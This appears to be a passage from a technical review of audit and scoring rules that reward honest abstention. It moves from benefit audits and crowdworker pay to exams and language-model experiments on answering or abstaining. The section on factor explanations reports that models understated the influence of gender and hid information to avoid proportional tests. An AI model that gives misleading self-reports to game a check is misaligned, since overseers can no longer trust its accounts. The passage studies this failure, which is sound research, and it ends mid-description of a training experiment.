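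To leave the least incentive to lie, the agency audits any claim that can't be true, skips applicants who would qualify whatever the truth about their claims, and draws the remaining audits uniformly from those who might have gained by lying. The draw is uniform because every successful lie wins the same benefit, so applicants would switch to whichever lie the agency audited least. If the benefit is worth 1 point and the fine is 3, lying stops paying once the chance of an audit reaches 25%. This is the same condition, q(1 + F) ≥ 1, that determines whether a worker profits from a label she knows is wrong.

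Working out who might have gained is harder. Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because the facts about an applicant can combine in so many ways. If the agency has a fixed number of benefits and gives them to the highest scorers, the problem is NP-hard even with four applicants. Even with two applicants, calculating how much incentive to lie remains is #P-hard, which puts it in a class of counting problems that computer scientists consider harder still. These are worst cases, and the paper gives efficient methods for some common scoring formulas. A requester whose workers can say only "yes", "no" or "I'm not sure" can compare the payoffs of all three.

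In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), some claims pay more than others. One simulation has three types of claim, which pay 1, 2 and 3 points, and the penalty for a false claim is its payment plus 1.5. If q is the chance that a claim is audited, someone entitled to 1 point can expect 2 − 3.5q from claiming 2 and 3 − 4.5q from claiming 3. To keep everyone honest, the agency has to audit slightly more than 29% of claims for 2 points and 44% of claims for 3. It never needs to audit claims for 1 point, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

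The agency may prefer to let some people lie if audits are expensive. For any set of audit rates, everyone entitled to more than a certain amount tells the truth, and everyone entitled to less makes whichever false claim pays best. A larger penalty lets the agency audit less. Adjusting the rates after seeing how many people make each claim doesn't help, provided that no single person can noticeably change those numbers and that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments.

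The agency has to audit slightly more than the borderline rate because Das and colleagues assume that indifferent people do whatever is worst for the agency. In an example with two claims, the borderline rate is 25%. The agency's payoff is close to 1.875 at rates just above that, but 0.25 at exactly 25%, where everyone might claim the larger amount. The agency can always do slightly better by lowering the rate toward 25% without reaching it, so no rate is optimal. Thresholds for labeling work have a similar problem, since a worker whose confidence is exactly at the threshold has no reason to prefer abstaining.

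Like Townsend's borrower, an honest applicant in either model never pays a penalty, whereas an honest worker sometimes does.

### Whether to check abstentions

Like the claim for 1 point, an abstention is not worth faking for a worker who could earn more by answering. If the worker already knows how confident she is and can only answer or abstain, the requester loses nothing by leaving abstentions unchecked. He pays the same for an abstention whatever the right answer is, so checking it would only take time that an expert could spend on a label.

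Moving those checks to the labels can raise the threshold, though, if he fixes the number of checks. Suppose he pays in full for unchecked labels and sets the fine at 132, which gives a threshold of about 75% at an audit rate of 3%, but always checks three labels, however many the worker submits. If she labels only the 60 photographs she is certain of, he checks 5% of her labels, and she would add one more only if she were about 85% sure of it. He can avoid this by fixing the audit rate instead, or by paying the same for unchecked labels as for abstentions.

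If abstentions go unchecked, workers may abstain to avoid effort. Asking them for a best guess on some abstentions can discourage this.

In the earlier example, examining a photograph counted as a loss of 0.05 points for the worker, and with a fine of 3 points for a wrong label, she needed an audit rate of about 10% to make looking worthwhile. Suppose the requester also demands a best guess whenever he checks an abstention, and fines her 0.2 points if the guess is wrong. He raises the fine for a wrong label to 3.2 to keep the threshold at 0.75. If the task is to name the bridge and a blind guess is right 10% of the time, a worker who always abstains without looking loses an average of 0.18 points per checked photograph. The audit rate needed to make looking worthwhile then falls to about 8%. On a yes-or-no question, where a blind guess is right half the time, it falls only to 9.4%.

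With gold questions, the requester gets this improvement without any extra checking, because he already knows the answers to the questions she skipped. If an expert reviews the work afterwards, the improvement isn't worth the extra checking in this example, because checking both labels and abstentions takes about eight expert judgments per 100 photographs, compared with about six for labels alone.

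He can also plant gold questions that he knows are easy and fine workers for abstaining on them. Suppose he considers the photographs that the worker can recognise with 95% confidence easy. A fine of 0.2 points for each checked abstention on those would also lower the required audit rate to about 8%, and an honest worker would lose no points. But if he misjudges which photographs are easy, he punishes workers for admitting that they can't tell.

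A best guess is less useful when someone abstains to hide what she knows, for example to avoid giving a friend's essay a bad grade, because she can guess wrong on purpose. If she always did so on yes-or-no questions, she would be right much less than half the time, and the requester would notice. If she guessed at random instead, the requester would need other evidence, such as her answers to equally difficult questions.

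### Reserving some checks for a random draw

Sometimes the checker can test directly for hidden information. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rate how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. In one question, John did well on mathematics problems in an interview and Helen did badly, and the model had to say who was good at mathematics. One model answered "John" and rated the importance of gender at zero, but its answer changed when the researchers altered the gender.

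The researchers altered each part of a question three times and recorded how often the answer changed. The penalty was the squared difference between this frequency and the model's rating of the part's importance. Testing every part takes many trials, so a checker might test each part with a probability proportional to its rating. A model could then avoid all tests by rating everything zero. A truthful report would still incur a penalty on average, because three trials measure a part's influence only roughly. The model therefore has the same incentive to understate as the worker who is 95% sure and states 0.89. A bonus for each tested part has the opposite effect, because the model can then gain by rating irrelevant parts as important.

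As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose spreading a reserved share of the tests evenly over all parts, whatever the model reports. They prove that if this share is above a certain minimum, the truthful report has a better expected score than a report that rates everything zero. The theorem compares only those two reports, so a partly false report could still score better than the truthful one.

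The minimum depends on how much each part really matters, and it can be well above 10%. Suppose a question has five parts. Altering either of the first two changes the answer half the time, and altering any of the other three never does. The checker then has to reserve more than 45% of the tests, according to the formula in the paper's proof. If altering either of the first two changes the answer 90% of the time instead, reserving 8.5% is enough, because three trials then measure their influence with less noise.

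The paper's figure of 10% comes from simulations. Zhang and colleagues used the measured influences from 4,000 model-question pairs to calculate which report would score best on average. When the chance of testing a part was proportional to its stated importance, the best reports were truthful about 63% of the parts and rated the other 37% zero. In a subsample of 600, making 10% of the tests independent of the report made about 98% of ratings truthful, and the result was the same under two other proper scoring rules. When all tests were independent of the report, all ratings were truthful.

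Zhang and colleagues also simulated partly false reports and found that truthful reports scored better than all of them once the reserved share reached 10%. Their formula for the expected score can still reward small distortions, however. Suppose the checker tests one part per question on average and reserves 60% of the tests. For the question with two parts that each change the answer half the time, a truthful report then has an average penalty of 0.053. If the model also gives each of the three irrelevant parts an importance of 0.05, the average penalty falls to 0.050, because the false ratings draw tests away from the two parts with noisy measurements. Dividing each penalty by the probability of the test would remove this incentive too. The reserved share would keep that probability well above zero and so limit the size of any single penalty.

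The researchers then asked five commercial language models to choose among possible reports. When the models were shown the expected reward for each report, they nearly always hid everything under proportional testing and told the truth under random testing. They chose the truthful report much less often when they were told only the testing rule and had to work out the rewards themselves. In a 20-round game with running scores, the two strongest models hid more under proportional testing than under random testing, and the difference appeared early.

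## Experiments with people: paid workers and examinees

The payment rules so far assume that an answerer can work out, or at least learn, which report pays best. Shah and Zhou tried theirs on people in nine tasks, which they posted on Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013. Each task came in three versions:

- In the baseline version, workers earned a fixed bonus for each gold question they got right and had no button for skipping.
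- The skip version added an "I'm not sure" button and the multiplicative rule, under which every right gold answer raises the bonus by a set proportion and any wrong one cancels it.
- The confidence version also let workers mark an answer as "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure", and a mistake at the lower level cost only part of the bonus.

Thirty-five workers did each version of each task, which makes 945 worker-tasks. Every worker also received a few cents regardless of their answers. To take part, workers needed to have done at least 100 tasks before, with at least 95% of their work approved. This probably kept out many of the people who click at random, whom the payment rule is meant to discourage.

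The table gives the design of each task. The thresholds and top bonuses follow from the starting amounts and multipliers in the paper's appendix.

| Task | Questions | Gold questions | Audit rate | Threshold, skip version | Top bonus, baseline (cents) | Top bonus, skip version (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge, yes or no | 21 | 3 | 14% | 0.67 | 15 | 20 |
| License plates, typed | 18 | 4 | 22% | 0.33 | 40 | 50 |
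| Dog breeds, ten options | 85 | 7 | 8% | 0.5 | 56 | 100 |
| Heads of countries, four options | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.33 | 10 | 20 |
| Continents of flags, four options | 126 | 8 | 6% | 0.5 | 32 | 51 |
| Textures, eight options | 24 | 4 | 17% | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| Blurry film certificate, typed | 11 | 2 | 18% | 0.33 | 40 | 50 |
| Blurry page of a play, typed | 12 | 2 | 17% | 0.33 | 40 | 50 |
| Audio clips, typed | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.33 | 40 | 50 |

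In five of the tasks the threshold was only one third, so the rule rewarded workers for submitting answers they thought more likely wrong than right. A worker who was 40% sure of a license plate did best to type it in. Marking ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation in typed answers, but a single wrong letter made the whole answer wrong.

The task on heads of countries had a flaw that could have let a worker exceed the threshold without knowing any of the names. One of the four options was never correct and another was correct for only three of the 20 names, so one of the remaining two must have been correct for at least nine. A worker who noticed this could have chosen that option every time and been right at least 45% of the time.

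### Errors, skips and cost

Among the questions that workers attempted, the share of wrong answers was much lower in the skip and confidence versions than in the baseline. Workers skipped about 20% of the bridge photographs, and the error rate was 75% lower than in the baseline. They skipped 25% of the dog breeds, and the error rate fell by 60%. In a transcription task with 12 items and two gold questions, they skipped 25% and the error rate fell by 50%. In the confidence version, answers that workers marked with more confidence were more often right, as Shah and Zhou expected.

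Workers could cut their error rate by 75% without becoming more careful, just by skipping the questions they would otherwise guess. Suppose baseline workers can't make out 20 bridges in 100 and guess, getting ten wrong, and get 2.5 wrong among the other 80. Their error rate is 12.5%. If they skip the 20 and do as well as before on the rest, their error rate on attempted questions is 2.5 in 80, or 3.1%, which is 75% lower.

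The three versions cost about the same, and the skip and confidence versions were cheaper in most tasks. The researchers averaged each worker's pay over 100 random draws of gold questions so that luck in the draw would not distort the comparison. How much the skip version saves depends on workers' accuracy. In the dog task, a worker who answered everything would have earned more on average under the skip version than in the baseline only if she was right more than about 91% of the time. At 80% accuracy, she could expect a bonus of 21 cents under the skip version, compared with 45 cents in the baseline. Part of the saving therefore came from workers who lost their bonus through ordinary mistakes. Even so, the feedback the researchers requested included several compliments and no complaints.

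Skipping leaves the requester with fewer labels, so Shah and Zhou repeated the majority-vote comparison from their simulations using the real answers to the five multiple-choice tasks. They picked 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 workers for each question, took a majority vote, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the correct answer tied with one other, they counted it as half right. The skip version still had the lower error rate in most cases, and in many its error rate was at most half the baseline's.

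This comparison puts the skip version at some disadvantage because it holds the number of workers constant instead of the number of votes. With a fifth of the answers missing, five workers supply an average of four votes per photograph, and fewer on the hard ones. But the comparison also favours the skip version by using a plain majority vote on both sides. Better methods exist for combining complete sets of answers, such as giving more weight to workers who seem accurate, but Shah and Zhou didn't use them because nobody had yet adapted them to answers with skips. A requester who already uses one of these methods would probably gain less from adding a skip button than these results suggest.

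### The button and the payment

The baseline and the skip version differed in more than the payment rule. The skip version had an extra button, and its instructions for the bridge task told workers to mark "I'm not sure" if they weren't sure. A cooperative worker could do that without considering the bonus. The skip version's top bonus was also higher, by about a quarter in some tasks and double in the task on heads of countries.

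The payment may also have made workers look harder. Suppose a worker is certain of 20 bridges and can raise her chance of being right about the last one from 50% to 95% by enlarging the photograph. In the baseline, enlarging it adds 2.25 cents to her average bonus if the photograph is gold, or 0.32 cents overall, since the chance that it is gold is one in seven. In the skip version, she has 13.3 cents at stake from the other two gold questions. Looking and then answering adds 5.6 cents compared with skipping if the photograph is gold, or 0.81 cents overall. Her financial incentive to look is two and a half times as large, so some of the fall in errors could come from extra effort instead of honest skipping.

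These three versions are not enough to separate the causes, but three others would have helped. One would add the button and its instructions but keep the baseline payment of 5 cents for each right gold answer and nothing for a skip. Skipping never earns more than answering under that rule, so any skips would show how far workers respond to the button and the wording alone. A second would keep the multiplicative payment but remove the button, so any improvement on the baseline would have to come from effort. A third would keep the button but use an additive rule set to the same threshold, which would show whether multiplying matters in practice.

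The confidence version gives a little support, because it shows that workers could tell their better answers from their worse ones, and every rule in the earlier sections depends on that ability. But they might have reported their confidence just as accurately for a flat fee.

In an earlier version of the paper, Shah and Zhou note that workers completed the three versions at nearly the same speed, and they infer that the payment rules didn't attract different kinds of worker. The similar speeds show that the versions were about equally popular, but they are weaker evidence that the same kinds of people chose each one.

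Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They doubt that workers would work out the best policy in a short trial, and they wouldn't expect the results to change significantly if they had promised moderately different amounts. In theory, a worker facing a multiplier of 1.5 should abstain when less than 67% confident, and one facing a multiplier of 1.25 when less than 80% confident. If workers would have behaved much the same under either, the experiment tests the combined effect of a skip option, an instruction and a threatening bonus rule, but not whether the formula puts the threshold where the requester wants it.

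This is plausible because little money is at stake. A worker who is certain about 20 bridges and flips a coin for the last one loses less than half a cent on average.

### Marking several answers

Shah and colleagues also tested approval voting on Mechanical Turk, in which a worker marks every option she thinks possible and each extra mark reduces her bonus by a fraction ρ. They call these trials a preliminary check on the basic hypotheses behind the approach and report that the results support the approach.

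Approval voting raises the same problem of interpretation, because it changes both how workers answer and how they are paid. The clearest test of the payment would keep the form the same and change ρ. The worker with probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, who marks two options when ρ is 0.2, should mark three when it is 0.1, because the third option makes up 10.5% of the total probability of the first three. If workers marked the same number of options at both levels, the requester would know that they were responding to the form rather than the payment.

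The idea that people have partial knowledge worth collecting comes from research on tests. Shah and colleagues cite the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who observed in 1953 that people taking objective tests often feel they can rule out some answers and then guess among the rest. He proposed asking them to cross out every answer they considered wrong. In 1956, he and his coauthors reported clear evidence that partial information influences how people answer multiple-choice questions.

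### Exams that deduct marks

Exams that deduct marks for wrong answers are a useful case because examinees can have partial knowledge. The examiner marks every answer, so the audit rate is 1, and the deduction is the fine, F. Questions with five options commonly carry a deduction of a quarter of a mark, which makes the average gain from a blind guess zero. The threshold is then F/(1 + F), or 20%. An examinee's favourite among five options is always at least 20% likely to be right, so she can never raise her expected mark by leaving a question blank. If she has ruled out one option, guessing among the other four gains her 0.06 marks on average. If she has ruled out two, guessing gains her 0.17, so leaving 20 such questions blank gives up more than three marks on average.

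An examinee who has time to finish may still leave such a question blank for several reasons. She may dislike risk. Suppose she would accept 0.57 marks for certain instead of a coin flip between 0 and 2, and that this attitude doesn't depend on her total so far (constant absolute risk aversion). Her threshold is then 31% instead of 20%, so she answers if she has ruled out two options but not if she has ruled out only one. Or she may mind losing marks more than she likes gaining them. If a lost mark counts twice as much for her as a gained one, her threshold is 33%. Or she may doubt that the option she ruled out is really wrong.

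All three examinees leave the same question blank, so an examiner can't tell them apart by counting blanks. He can learn more by asking them afterwards to answer the skipped questions with no deduction for wrong answers. If they get clearly more than 20% right, they would have scored higher by answering those questions in the exam. To find out whether they were cautious or underconfident, he would also have to ask how sure they were. These thresholds were calculated for invented examinees, so they don't show how common such attitudes are among real ones.

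A pass mark complicates matters further. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and an examinee who wants only to pass is certain that she has exactly 50 marks. She should leave every doubtful question blank, even one on which she is 90% sure. If she has 49, she should answer one more question, even if she has no idea of the answer, because otherwise she will fail. Two people with the same knowledge and attitude to risk can therefore behave in opposite ways because their totals differ by one mark.

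Results from exams also don't carry over to spot checks, where larger fines make risk aversion matter more. Suppose the examiner marked only one answer in ten and gave full marks for the rest. To keep the threshold at 20%, he would have to raise the deduction from 0.25 to 11.5 marks. The examinee whose threshold rose to 31% under the small deduction would now answer only if she was more than 99.99% sure. This assumes that her attitude to risk stays constant over such large losses, which is unlikely for most people.

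An examiner can also do without deductions. Shah considers an exam that already has rules for grading right and wrong answers, where the examiner now wants to let students skip questions. He requires that a student who skips nothing get the same grade as before, and that students skip exactly when their confidence is below the threshold, t. The only scheme that meets both requirements gives a skipped question the grade the student would get on average if she answered it and had probability t of being right.

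Suppose an exam has ten questions worth one mark each, with five extra marks for a perfect paper, and the confidence threshold for answering is 60%. A student with nine right answers and one skip gets 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 9 = 12.6 marks. Answering the last question would have given her 15 marks if she was right and 9 if she was wrong, so it is worthwhile only if she is more than 60% sure. The scheme never takes marks away, but a student who hands in a blank paper gets about 6 marks out of 15, which many teachers would find hard to accept. Shah proves the result for students who want the highest average grade, but doesn't test the scheme on a class.

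### Varying the audit rate and the fine separately

The theory's sharpest predictions are about what happens when a requester changes the audit rate and the fine independently. Shah and Zhou's experiments don't test these predictions, because each task has only one audit rate and one threshold. Across tasks, the audit rates range from 6% to 22% and the thresholds from 33% to 67%, but other things differ too. The flag task had the lowest audit rate and was also the longest. If workers guessed more on flags than on bridges, the cause could be the rarer checks, the lower threshold, boredom or the difficulty of flags. An exam in which the examiner marks everything doesn't test the predictions either, because its audit rate never changes.

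An experiment could have four groups of workers label the same photographs, with a different combination of audit rate and fine for each group. On a platform that forbids penalties, the requester could give each worker a starting balance and deduct fines from it. The table shows the threshold the theory predicts for each group if a correct label earns 1 point when checked and abstaining earns nothing.

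| Audit rate | Fine | Threshold if unchecked labels earn 1 point | Threshold if unchecked labels earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 50% | 39 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| 10% | 7 | None: workers answer everything | 0.875 |
| 10% | 39 | 0.75 | 0.975 |

If unchecked labels earn full pay, workers in the first and last groups should skip the same photographs, even though one group faces five times as many checks. If unchecked labels earn nothing, only the fine should affect which photographs workers skip.

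Comparing the first and last groups would be especially informative, because risk aversion should make workers in the last group abstain more than those in the first, while learning from their own pay should make them abstain less. A worker who guesses on ten photographs, each time 60% sure, has an 11% chance of avoiding any fine at the higher audit rate and a 66% chance at the lower one.

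## Experiments: language models when every answer is checked

A spot check can encourage honest abstention only if the answerer responds to the scoring rule. Researchers who study language models have mostly tested this in the easiest case, where a program compares every answer with the truth. Some put the rule in the prompt. Others use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, whether or not the prompt mentions the scoring. A rule that has no effect in the prompt may still change the model's behavior through training, so evidence about one method is weak evidence about the other.

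### How right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain confident falsehoods in two steps. When a model first learns to predict text, it can pick up the patterns in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

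Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. But developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues found in a 2025 preprint that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They compare the models to students who bluff in a written exam by giving an exact date when they know only the season. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, finds that four other widely used benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer. He adds that some developers also train models on benchmark questions, in which case the zero for abstaining directly affects what the model learns.

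Ranking models by accuracy alone can be misleading. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini was more accurate, but deducting only 0.09 points per wrong answer would rank GPT-5-mini first. When the prompt told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. It had originally been right on 43% of the questions it answered, but only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

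Few outsiders can see how companies choose between versions of a model, so that part of the argument is hard to test, but the effect of the reward is easier to study. In an early experiment, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) trained three open models with either a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, or a reward that also penalised errors. They then scored all the models by a rule that penalised errors, at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. The models trained with penalties did better in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Training on right-or-wrong rewards therefore seems to produce more guessing, at least in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

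### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule, or "open rubric", to each benchmark question. For a threshold of 0.75, they tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and that an abstention counts as 75% correct. This is the fully checked baseline's rule that gives 0.75 points for abstaining, which is equivalent to a fine of 3. The fine has to match the threshold in the instruction. Moon notes that the 2025 preprint printed a penalty of 2 for this threshold. With a fine of 2, the threshold is 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering when told to abstain.

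In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the proposal on four frontier models using SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. The table shows the share of right answers when the prompt stated no rule, and the average score per question with a fine of 1.

| Model | Right answers, no rule stated | The same, with consistency check | Score, no rule stated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated, with check |
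|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who ranks models by accuracy would leave out the consistency check, because it lowers the share of right answers for all four. With the rule in the prompt, the check raises every model's score at every fine the researchers tried. (When the fine was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

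The models also responded to the rule without the check. Stating a fine of 1 raised their scores by between 0.03 and 0.20 points, and they abstained more at higher thresholds, but not enough. At fines of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on everything. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a fine of 3, and fewer than 90% at a fine of 9.

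Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, and it may be, but a model that judged its chances well could also get a negative score if it didn't compare them with the threshold. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows the rule on a benchmark won't necessarily choose a sensible threshold when none is given.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

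Moon looked for the source of such failures in smaller models whose training is public. The main study covers 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three stages in the training of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. Moon gave the models the rule from Kalai and colleagues at several thresholds. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

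At a threshold of 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although under the rule a higher threshold should lead to more abstention.

At a threshold of 0.5, 93% of questions were already skipped, so abstention had little room to rise. But four other models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions when the prompt included the line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

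Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model whose confidence stays fixed should never skip a question at a threshold of 0.75 and then answer it at 0.9. Without the extra line, checkpoints made such reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% in the worst case. Other changes in wording also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 24% of the questions when the prompt expressed the rule as a fine of 3 points, and on 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. They abstained on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold and only asked them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know.

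To test whether poor self-knowledge was to blame, Moon showed each model its own answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described an abstract quiz with no actual question. One larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 with a real question, but its abstention rate on its own answers rose by only 3.4 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

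Moon didn't run these tests on frontier models, so it is unclear whether they fail in the same way. Moon cites a study called RiskEval in which abstention hardly changed with the stated fine, but the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also found that a mid-sized model, Gemma 27B, abstained more at higher thresholds. When the prompt stated no threshold, Gemma tended to abstain if its confidence was below about 39%. When the prompt did state one, Gemma still abstained more at lower confidence, but gave its own confidence too little weight. Raising the threshold by 10 percentage points had the same effect as lowering confidence by about 15 points.

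### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also decide which answers to release instead of leaving that to the model. Moon made each checkpoint answer every question, then asked it whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon calibrated these probabilities on questions with known answers and released only the answers above the threshold. This left answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With a fine of 1, the method earned about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 when the models decided for themselves with the extra line in the prompt.

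The conversion works only if the known questions resemble the new ones. When Moon fitted it to TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the scores fell below what the models would have earned by always abstaining. The conversion also needs a fair number of checked answers. For one model at the same threshold, it lost points when Moon fitted it to 100 checked answers but gained points with 200. A requester who can check only a limited number of answers could therefore use those checks to measure how reliable a model's confidence is, instead of using them to impose fines.

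### Rewards for abstaining and fines for errors

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models don't treat a reward for abstaining and a penalty for errors as interchangeable, although in theory they are. The prompts include a request for the model's confidence, the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstains, a second prompt requires its best guess, which shows whether it was right to abstain.

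The next table shows the results when they tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA questions with the score for one outcome set to an extreme value. The fourth column gives the confidence above which answering has the higher expected score.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold implied | Share of given answers that were wrong | Share of wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
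| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 40.0% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | None: always abstain | 28.5% | 77.6% |

When the fine rose from 1 to 100, the model made about as many errors as before and would have lost an average of 42 points per answer, although it should have answered only when almost certain. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 had a much larger effect, and Zong and colleagues conclude that this reward matters far more than the fine. But even with the higher reward, GPT-5 mini still gave two thirds of the answers that it would have got right, when it should always have abstained because no answer could earn more than 1 point.

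Moon's models barely responded to the abstention reward, which equals the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Moon suggests that the two results are consistent if models respond to whether a prompt rewards abstaining but not to the size of the reward. Sentences without numbers can also change behaviour. When Zong and colleagues removed the five principles and kept the points, the error rate among the answers GPT-5 mini gave rose from 36% to 42%, a bigger change than the hundredfold fine produced. When they removed the request for a confidence figure, the share of questions the model answered fell from 56% to 25%.

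The full prompt often helped models choose better which questions to skip. On PopQA, it did better than a cutoff on stated confidence for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B when both methods answered the same number of questions. For GPT-5 mini, the cutoff did slightly better, with 32% of the answers given being wrong, compared with 36% for the full prompt.

### Telling a model how often it will be checked

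Kalai and colleagues, Moon, and Zong and colleagues all leave the audit rate out of their prompts, so the stated points apply to every answer. Adding it would make the task harder, because the model would have to combine the fine with the audit rate to find the threshold. If the requester checks one answer in ten and pays in full for the rest, a threshold of 0.75 requires a fine of 39 instead of 3. GPT-5 mini did not respond to a fine of 100, so there is little reason to expect it to make this calculation. If the requester rewards abstaining instead of fining errors, the same threshold requires a reward of 0.975 instead of 0.75, and Moon's small models hardly reacted to changes of that size.

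Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that commercial models were less truthful when they had to work out the expected rewards themselves, which is the closest evidence on stated audit rules. Wu and colleagues, cited by Moon, similarly found that frontier models refused more questions as the stated fine grew, but not in the way that would maximise their score. The models chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and comparing expected scores.

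A requester who relies on a prompt can therefore calculate the threshold himself and state only that, or reward unchecked answers and abstentions equally so that the audit rate doesn't matter.

### Training with a reward for abstaining

A model can learn from a scoring rule without understanding it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite, with 2 billion parameters, and Qwen, with 4 billion, on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and the reward for "I don't know" varied between training runs. The prompt always included an instruction to answer only if certain, so the differences between rows in the table come from the reward. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

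| Pay for abstaining | Threshold implied | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Before training, Granite got 45% right and 49% wrong, and Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong. Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose. At a reward of −0.5 neither model abstained, which is the best policy because the most likely of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right. At 0.3, Qwen's average score rose from 0.40 to 0.50 points per question. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the rise in abstention was much larger than that.

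Granite's collapse into abstaining on every question barely lowered its score under the rule, though it looks like a training failure. When an abstention earns 0.3 points, always abstaining scores 0.30 per question, while the behaviour Granite learned when abstentions earned nothing would have scored 0.32. A model gains little by answering if it can identify few questions on which it is more than 65% likely to be right, but its abstentions don't help a requester who wants answers.

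Collapse is also hard to reverse. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response is "I don't know", they all score the same and the model has nothing to learn from. *Honesty Is a Race* found a similar collapse when answering was worthwhile only above 90% accuracy. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues on the same problem.

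Training can also fail to produce abstentions. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, so training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With a 0.25-point penalty for abstaining, it ended up with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first trained it on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". Because the replacements were random, they could teach the model to abstain but not which questions to abstain on. After further training on mathematics, with the penalty for abstaining raised to 0.5 points, it got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. They present the loss of correct answers as worthwhile because errors fell to about half their original level. Under the reward used in its mathematics training, however, this model averaged −0.11 points per question,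 while the one that never abstained averaged 0.32.

### Training one model for many thresholds

A model that serves several users has to adjust to the threshold each one states. Terven and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the threshold in a model's prompt from the one in its reward. They trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions with stated thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9. With a reward threshold of t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t and an abstention earned 0, which is the usual penalty scheme with all scores multiplied by 1 − t. In one version, t matched the threshold in the prompt. In a control version, the prompts varied in the same way, but t was always 0.75.

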